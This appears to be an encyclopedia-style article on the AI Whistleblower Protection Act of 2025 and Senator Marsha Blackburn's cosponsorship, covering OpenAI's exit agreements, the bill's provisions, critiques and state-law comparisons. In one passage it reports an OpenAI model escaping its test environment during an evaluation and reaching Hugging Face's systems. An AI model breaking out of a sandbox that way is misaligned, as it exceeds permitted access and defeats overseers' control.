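# Marsha Blackburn and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025

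## Why the bill was written and who introduced it, 2024 to May 2025

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792 in the 119th Congress. The bill is meant to stop employers from punishing workers who report dangers or lawbreaking connected with artificial intelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of five original cosponsors, the senators who had signed on to the bill when it was introduced. The other four were Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz.

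Blackburn moved from the House of Representatives to the Senate in 2019. She chairs the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and a Commerce subcommittee that handles consumer protection and data privacy, according to her office's *Data Privacy*. Her best-known technology bills are the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers platforms' duties to children, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

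### OpenAI's exit agreements

The bill grew out of a dispute at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI two years earlier as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to think that the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, and he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Departing staff who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and he told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth.

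The agreement bound people for life. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen the agreement, wrote that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. That secrecy helps explain why the practice went unnoticed for so long. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the threat to equity seems to go back to 2017. The threat came to light only after Kokotajlo confirmed on the web forum LessWrong, on 11 May 2024, that he had not signed. Vox published Piper's investigation six days later.

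Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, but documents leaked to Vox the following week suggested that he had. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. OpenAI then told former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed, and promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork.

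That settled the matter for OpenAI's former staff but did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that OpenAI had been free to propose such terms and that any other AI company still could. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep an employee quiet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and Grassley's questions

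On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

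The signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to use vested benefits to punish it
- to set up an anonymous channel for concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, so long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

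They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them. The later bill rests on this legal argument. They addressed their requests to companies, though Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he wanted lawmakers to act too. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

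The dispute reached Congress within weeks. On 1 July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, about a formal complaint they had filed there. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes allegations that went beyond nondisparagement. The whistleblowers claimed that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before any disclosure to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower awards. Whistleblowers also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press for a report that ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

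Two of the bill's eventual backers then wrote to Altman separately. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led a letter from five senators about OpenAI's safety testing, cybersecurity and employment practices, as reported in DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims*. Grassley sent his own on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July. He was worried that the company's nondisclosure agreements, contracts that forbid a worker to reveal specified information, were stifling reports that the law already protected. Grassley (2024) put three questions, with answers due by 15 August:

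1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each one?
3. How many SEC investigations had the company faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question was the most pointed, since a company that made its staff ask permission before talking to the government would have records of their requests. Grassley also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. A later Post story, reprinted in the Press Herald as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), treated his letter as a sign that pressure on the company now came from both parties. Grassley wrote that he had been warning about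 restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade, and Luskin traces his interest in whistleblowing to his work on the False Claims Act in 1986.

### The gap in existing law

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants in the executive branch. It protects them when they report a breach of any law or rule, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). A government scientist can therefore warn of such a danger without naming a broken law. The act does not cover researchers at private AI companies.

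No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected them industry by industry, or for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* gives an older count of at least 18 industry-specific statutes. Such statutes cover railroad workers and employees of food processors. The tech industry has none, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

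AI employees can sometimes use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of corporate scandals to protect staff of publicly traded companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the law covers only reports of securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. In the OpenAI complaint, people worried about the safety of AI systems therefore had to argue about securities regulation.

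State law provides some of the missing protection. California, where most of the leading AI developers are headquartered, has a strong whistleblower statute that covers reports to the government or inside the company, but only when the worker reports a violation of a law or regulation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, identifies this limit as the most important gap for AI employees. A few states go further. Illinois protects a worker who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as another exception. Judge-made law may also help, but LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether it will apply.

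Bullock and Arnold describe a case in which existing law might not protect a whistleblower. A company's routine safety test reveals that someone could trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. It then fires an employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency. It is highly uncertain whether the company broke any law, so the employee may have no legal recourse.

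Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer could sue an engineer who hands over internal test results to prove a danger that breaks no law.

In 2024, most employees of the leading AI companies had some protection if they could point to a broken law. They lacked protection for warning about a danger that was not yet illegal, and there was no clear federal rule that employees could not sign away such rights in a contract. S. 1792 addresses both gaps. It takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law for civil servants, adds national security to public health and safety, and applies it to private employers.

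### The introduction on 15 May 2025

The official text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is dated 15 May, as is the House version. Hansen, writing for the trade outlet MeriTalk, reported that the bill appeared on 14 May.

Three of the six senators are Republicans (Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley of Missouri) and three are Democrats (Coons of Delaware, Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 3460* (2025), with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as cosponsor. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already included AI whistleblower provisions in a broader AI civil rights bill in the fall of 2024, but that bill died in committee.

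In the launch release from Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, four of the eight lawmakers gave differing reasons for the bill. Blackburn was not one of them.

**Grassley** argued for the bill on oversight grounds, saying that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. In remarks his office published in June, he added that AI whistleblowers had come to him in person, and that nondisclosure agreements that keep people from talking to Congress violate free speech. He also answered an objection from his own side, saying that government is a legitimate referee within free enterprise and that the bill would not end companies' rights to confidentiality.

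Senator Coons was concerned that tech companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do, and he called the bill one of several tools for correcting that. His office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) tied the bill to his earlier Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which has a similar aim.

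**Schatz** kept to the speed of AI development and the need to know about the risks that come with it.

Obernolte called the protection of people who report AI security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security". He was an unexpected supporter of a bill that places new limits on AI companies. Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind a provision, then moving through the House, to preempt (override) state AI laws. His support suggests that a ban on retaliation could appeal even to a lawmaker who wanted states to regulate AI less. Bullock and Arnold explain his support by pointing out that the bill requires little of companies, which only have to refrain from punishing people who make lawful reports.

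Six organizations endorsed the bill. The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing in general, while the Center for AI Policy, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation work on AI. No AI company is among them, but Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from the industry in the bill's first weeks.

### What a cosponsor commits to, and what referral means

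A Senate bill has one sponsor and any number of cosponsors. Senators generally understand cosponsorship as a sign of support, but it doesn't bind them, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023) against equating it with a vote for final passage. Senators cosponsor for many reasons, some unrelated to the bill's text, and they may no longer support a bill after it is amended. A cosponsor can withdraw if no other senator objects.

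Senators also sometimes cosponsor bills out of courtesy. Everett Dirksen, an Illinois Republican, told the Senate in 1967 that he might add his name to a fifty-page bill without knowing what was in it, to avoid offending a colleague. There is no evidence that Blackburn did this with S. 1792. But her cosponsorship shows only that she was willing to back the bill publicly from the first day, so establishing her reasons requires other evidence.

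Cosponsors do little to help a bill advance. A 1997 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that cosponsored bills were somewhat more likely to get a committee's attention and slightly more likely to come out of committee, and that cosponsorship had even less effect on final passage.

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), and the House sent H.R. 3460 to its Committee on Education and Workforce. Both committees handle employment law, the bill's main subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend a bill and vote to send it to the full chamber, or it can do nothing. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026), lists the later stages as passage by the Senate, passage by the House and the president's signature. Both chambers must agree on the same text. Among the bill's backers, Grassley chairs the Judiciary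 Committee and Blackburn chairs one of its subcommittees, but neither post gives any control over the HELP Committee's agenda. If the bill has not become law when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

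## What the bill would do

Apart from its title, S. 1792 has two sections. One defines terms, and the other bans retaliation, sets out how workers can enforce the ban and stops employers from using contracts to avoid it.

### Who would have protection

The bill covers employees and independent contractors, current and former. Covering contractors matters because AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 AI safety law. Former employees matter because OpenAI's exit agreements bound people who had already left. The ban on retaliation covers "post-employment" terms, so a company could not withdraw a former engineer's severance pay to punish them for a report.

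The bill defines an employer as any person engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the employer to develop AI, so it covers a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as the company that built the model. The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing workers for a protected report, or discriminating against them in any other way.

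### What they could report

The bill protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". A lapse counts even if it breaks no law and nothing has been stolen.

The bill defines two kinds of "AI violation". The first is any breach of federal law, however minor, that relates to AI or happens during its development, deployment or use. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure breaks no law.

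Bullock and Arnold consider this the bill's most important feature because law tends to lag behind new technology. Their example is Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear, and by the time courts had ruled on it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. The Supreme Court did not settle their legal status until 2005. Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent case in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection under existing law, but would have a good claim under S. 1792 if OpenAI had not dealt with the danger.

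In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a clause-by-clause critique, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. The law for civil servants, from which the bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger", has no such requirement. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and that the employer responded inadequately, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic measure as a defense. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle the phrase's meaning.

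The bill partly eases this problem by also protecting reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation. A whistleblower would therefore need reasonable grounds for thinking the company's response inadequate, but would not lose protection just because a court later disagreed. It is less clear that the bill covers a first warning, such as when an engineer discovers a danger and tells her supervisor the same day, because the company may not yet have had any chance to respond.

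The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. It is unclear how broad this exclusion is. A chatbot is a common commercial product, but AI is the product itself rather than a feature of it. The bill also defines artificial intelligence to include "a set of techniques, including machine learning", and the exclusion does not clearly apply to that part.

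### Who could receive a report

The U.S. Senate text lists these recipients:

- the appropriate regulatory official, or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- the worker's supervisor
- anyone else at the employer whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate, stop or otherwise address the misconduct

Workers may go to any of them first. The bill also protects people who start, testify in or assist an official investigation connected with such a report.

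The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists, watchdog groups or the general public. Bullock and Arnold defend this restriction because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee pass trade secrets to a competitor with impunity. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate action, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information, and they acknowledge that such a rule would be unprecedented in the United States.

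The bill protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence could lose her protection. S. 1792 does not extend the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. An employer might therefore argue that handing over secret test results about such a danger was not a lawful act.

### How a worker would enforce the ban

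A worker would start with the Department of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure in the US Congress's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, which protects aviation workers who report safety problems (49 U.S.C. 42121(b)). It works as follows:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation, and the department notifies the employer.
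2. The worker makes an initial showing that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Without it, the department dismisses the complaint. The employer can also prevent an investigation by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.
3. The department has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it issues a preliminary order, which can put the worker back in the job.
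4. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. An objection does not suspend reinstatement. If nobody asks for a hearing, the order becomes final and no court can review it.
5. After a hearing, the department has 120 days to issue a final order. Either side can then take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Under the bill, a worker has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, not that it was the main reason. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her without the report. A worker who files a frivolous complaint risks paying up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

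If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal district court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can demand a jury. Many contested cases could pass the 180-day limit because the periods for investigation, objections and a final order add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing.

The lawsuit has separate time limits. The bill bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts, and in every case after ten years. The text does not specify which of the first two limits controls when they differ. Gitau and colleagues apply whichever ends later, and the ten-year cap supports that reading because it would have no purpose if six years were already the maximum. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*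 describes the limit as a minimum of three years.

These long periods could mislead a worker, because she can go to court only after filing a complaint with the Department of Labor, and the deadline for that is 90 days. If she waited a year to complain, she would probably have lost her claim already.

A worker who wins would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs and reasonable attorneys' fees. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief.

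### An invented example

Suppose an engineer earns $240,000 a year at an AI company. She finds that its new model gives detailed help with attacks on water systems, but her managers decide to release it unchanged. She tells a Senate committee, and the company fires her on 1 March. She has until 30 May to file her complaint. She wins after nine months without work or other income.

A fired whistleblower owed nine months of back pay at $20,000 a month would have lost $180,000. The bill would double that to $360,000, before interest, legal costs and other damages. She would also get her job back.

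The bill would not help an employee who was fired after telling only a journalist about her concerns. If she had also told a congressional committee, she would have to show that her report to the committee contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the press disclosure alone.

Suppose she instead told her supervisor that outsiders could copy the model from a poorly secured server. This would count as an AI security vulnerability if the model was comparable to the state of the art at the time. She would not have to show a danger to the public or a poor response by the company. If the model was several generations old, her report would have to qualify as an "AI violation".

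### Criticisms from whistleblower advocates

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues called S. 1792 the strongest proposal of its kind, but identified three gaps in it and in two later proposals with similar protections. All three authors also worked on the July critique with Gitau, so the two documents represent much the same view.

The first gap is that S. 1792 does not stop a company from writing a nondisclosure agreement that frightens employees into silence, although it makes the agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report. The bill's ban on threats does not solve this, because it covers only threats made in response to a report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that sweeping agreements deter people who do not know they are unenforceable. They recommend copying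 the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it an offense merely to impose such an agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, and one led to an $18 million penalty.

Bullock and Arnold are more satisfied with the waiver clause, which they think "clearly resolves" the issue. It may do so in court, but the bill does not require companies to tell employees about the clause, and it cannot reassure employees who do not know about it.

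The second gap affects outside testers. A company that gives an academic free access to its model is not her employer, because it does not pay her. Nor is it the employer of an evaluation organization's staff, because that organization pays them. Companies can cut off either group's access after an unwelcome finding. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not researchers who examine public products on their own.

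Grassley encountered this problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which early cases often failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. He and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote that law's whistleblower provision, protested that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many for this reason. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

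The third gap is equity, which S. 1792 does not mention. Gitau and colleagues put the median self-reported pay of engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They think a worker could probably recover vested shares and have unvested ones counted in her back pay, but there is little case law, and one court has held that stock options are not wages. In the invented example, suppose the engineer also lost $180,000 of shares that would have vested during her nine months out of work. Her doubled back pay would be $720,000 with the shares included and $360,000 without them. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence in the bill could remove the doubt.

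In their July critique, Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, which are multiplying faster than federal ones, and to protect workers who refuse an unlawful order. They want it to help foreign workers, whose right to stay in the country may depend on their employer. The bill contains no fines, so they propose penalties of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. They also ask for court orders to keep workers in their jobs while a case continues. The aviation procedure already offers something similar, the preliminary reinstatement order.

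Luskin would extend the bill to cover reports that a company has ignored its own safety protocols. As written, the bill would cover a report that a company skipped a promised test only if skipping it broke federal law or left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed. She also notes that the bill offers whistleblowers no reward, and says Congress usually creates rewards when it sets standards for a whole industry. The SEC's reward program has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold.

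### Concerns of employers' lawyers

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned clients in June 2025 that they might face complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards or other "subjective concerns". It advised them to preserve internal messages about AI, train managers to handle reports and review their nondisclosure agreements. It also suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope, which could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

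The only legal duty the bill would impose on employers is not to retaliate, which is why Bullock and Arnold call it "minimally burdensome", though a careful employer would still spend money on records and training. The worry about subjective complaints seems overstated for reports of danger, because the danger must be substantial and specific. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harm would not qualify. The worry that the bill is too broad has a firmer basis, because the part on federal law has no threshold of seriousness. It would protect an office worker who reported that a hiring tool broke federal discrimination law.

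### Comparison with California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some workers who report dangers that break no law. Its threshold is much higher than the bill's, because the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines by the number of victims or the cost of the damage. The rules on reports and contracts are in *§ 1107.1* (2025).

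| | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Anyone in commerce who pays the worker | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power |
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Danger threshold | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
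| Agreements that silence staff | Unenforceable against a protected report | Unlawful to make |
| Relief during the case | Preliminary reinstatement order from the Department of Labor | Temporary court order |

The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from human control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. Hundreds of separate deaths would not count either, because they would not arise from a single incident.

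Bullock and Arnold imagine a model that someone could trick into planning cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. An employee could report this danger under S. 1792 but probably not under SB 53, because the damage is far below California's figure and a person would be directing the model. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, thinks a warning that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes would also meet the federal standard but probably not California's.

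SB 53 is stronger on some other points. It bars developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting, which largely closes the first gap Sayidali and colleagues found in the federal bill. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, and the largest ones must run an anonymous reporting channel. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, and any employee can report a breach to the authorities. This is close to the protection Luskin wants in federal law.

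Specialists disagree about what a whistleblower could recover in California. Two whistleblower lawyers criticize SB 53 in Bloomberg Government for not expressly allowing compensation for economic loss or emotional distress. LawAI argues that the remedies in the state's existing labor law apply, including damages, but that the maximum fine of $10,000 per violation is too small to deter a large AI company.

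## Blackburn's reasons and her record on AI since May 2025

Blackburn appears to have made no public statement about why she cosponsored S. 1792. Senator Grassley's office named her in its launch release without quoting her, and Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) did the same on 2 June. The lack of a quote alone means little, since Grassley's release doesn't quote Klobuchar or Hawley either.

Her own office's silence is more telling, because it publishes so much. Capitol Releases' online archive *Marsha Blackburn* holds 413 of her releases since January 2025. The ten items her office posted between 11 and 25 June 2025 include a photo of her with the mayor of Memphis and a complaint about Spotify's subscriptions, but nothing on S. 1792. In August 2026 her office's long account of her technology work covered bills on children's safety, music royalties, cloud storage and quantum computing,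 but not the whistleblower bill. The same account gives an idea of what occupied her in May 2025. She reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act on 14 May, the day before Grassley introduced S. 1792, and chaired a hearing on deepfakes that month to promote the NO FAKES Act.

Grassley may have wanted equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats who already dealt with technology, and Blackburn would have been an obvious person to ask. The U.S. Senate text names the six sponsors alternately by party. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the transcript of a hearing Blackburn held that September, lists her fellow sponsors Coons, Klobuchar and Hawley as members of the Judiciary subcommittee she chairs. Any account of why she agreed to sponsor the bill is an inference from her other work.

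### The fight over state AI laws, June and July 2025

Within weeks of cosponsoring the bill, Blackburn was at the center of a dispute over state AI laws. President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate. Lawmakers later made certain federal grants conditional on states holding back on AI regulation. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said $42 billion in broadband funding was at stake.

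Blackburn negotiated with Cruz over the moratorium while campaigning against it. On 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee for an online discussion of its dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The following week she offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions. She also signed a letter with Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky asking Senate Majority Leader John Thune to remove the provision. On 27 June her office said that the talks had failed and that she would try to strike it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

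Two days later she and Cruz had a deal after all. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* gives the terms. The pause would last five years, and it would apply to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. States could still enforce laws on:

- unfair or deceptive practices
- children's online safety
- child sexual abuse material
- publicity rights, meaning a person's control over the use of their name, voice and image

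Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that had endorsed S. 1792, found a loophole in the exemptions, which covered laws only if they did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI. The group argued that many child-safety laws would fail that test, as would Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Cantwell's staff circulated this and other objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

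Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said that the people who most needed protection did not accept the wording, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested adopting it by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

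Cruz and Blackburn gave different accounts of the agreement's collapse. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), Cruz said that Trump had called the agreement terrific and that "outside interests" had opposed it. Blackburn said there were problems with the language. Pressure from her own side may also have contributed. The Associated Press described a campaign by conservative governors, think tanks and activists. One of the activists, Mike Davis, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Blackburn used the same phrase in her releases the following winter.

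Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections of its own. She repeated this in a release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), and expanded on it a week later in a column, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025). In the column, she worried about copyright infringement, unauthorized copies of people's voices and likenesses, and AI-generated sexual abuse material, including images of children. She focused on harm to children, performers and users, and did not discuss people who work at AI companies or the large-scale dangers that worried the signatories of the Right to Warn letter.

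The episode is weak evidence about S. 1792. Obernolte backed both the whistleblower bill and overriding state AI laws, so a lawmaker could take either side on the moratorium and still support whistleblowers. Almost everyone voted as Blackburn did, so her bargaining reveals more about her priorities than her vote does. She was willing to accept a five-year pause in exchange for protecting certain state laws, and none of the four exemptions was for whistleblowers.

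### The Meta whistleblower hearing, September 2025

On 9 September 2025 Blackburn chaired a hearing on claims that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had buried research on child safety. Six current and former employees had made disclosures to the Judiciary Committee and to her office. Two of them testified: Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage, who had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality.

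Sattizahn described a study of Meta's VR headsets in Germany. His team found that underage children had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos, and he said that Meta then ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. He said the company had tightened its control over research after 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal findings about harm to teenagers. According to him, lawyers limited which questions researchers could ask, watched them collect data and sometimes altered the finished reports.

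Savage said that she was the first researcher assigned to find out whether Meta's VR software was safe for children. Meta did not assign anyone to do this until 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. She could not tell the senators what share of children were harmed, because Meta had not let her do the research and she had felt that pushing for it would put her job at risk.

Roll Call (2025) reported that Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies. The witnesses had alleged that lawyers narrowed the studies and removed unwelcome findings, which could be true however many studies Meta approved. Blackburn later asked Sattizahn in writing whether Meta had told the truth when the Washington Post put the allegations to it. Sattizahn (2025) answered in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's replies were "dishonest, at best".

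Blackburn called the witnesses brave, acknowledged that coming forward had not been easy, and said they had brought Congress closer to holding Big Tech accountable. She also recalled that she had held her first hearing with a Meta whistleblower nearly four years earlier. Her work on technology had therefore depended on company insiders well before Grassley wrote S. 1792, which is the best evidence that she had her own reasons to support it.

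In her opening statement, however, she asked Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and did not discuss the AI whistleblower bill or Meta's firing of Sattizahn. Grassley connected the hearing to whistleblower protection. He told the subcommittee that he had written to OpenAI about the silencing of whistleblowers, had since raised the same concerns with Meta, and had introduced his AI whistleblower bill in response. He then discussed Sattizahn, whom Meta had rated as exceeding expectations in March 2023. That October, Sattizahn warned his managers that the company was breaking the federal law on children's online privacy, and six months later Meta fired him. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and Blackburn's partner on the Kids Online Safety Act, also said that whistleblowers deserved more protection.

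S. 1792 might not have helped Sattizahn even if it had been law. The bill would cover a breach of the children's privacy law only if the breach was connected with AI, so a complaint about VR headsets might not qualify. Sattizahn told Blackburn that he had never worked directly on Meta's AI chatbots, although he had worked on the algorithms that rank content on Facebook.

An employee who exposed the chatbot policies Blackburn raised at the hearing would have a better claim. She and Blumenthal had written to Meta in April about policies that let its chatbots hold sensual conversations with children. An employee who reported those policies to her subcommittee could argue that they broke federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger to public health. The bill would therefore protect some of the people her child-safety work depends on, whether or not she supported it for that reason.

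After the hearing, Blackburn continued to pursue Meta's research. On 17 September she led a bipartisan letter asking Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all internal research on users under 13 and the company's rules for reviewing research proposals, according to her office's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025). Grassley pursued the alleged retaliation, which is the issue S. 1792 addresses. In July 2026 two of the four anonymous whistleblowers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, went public with claims that Meta had retaliated against them. They took the claims to Grassley, who wrote to the company about them, according to a letter from his office (2026).

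### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, December 2025 to March 2026

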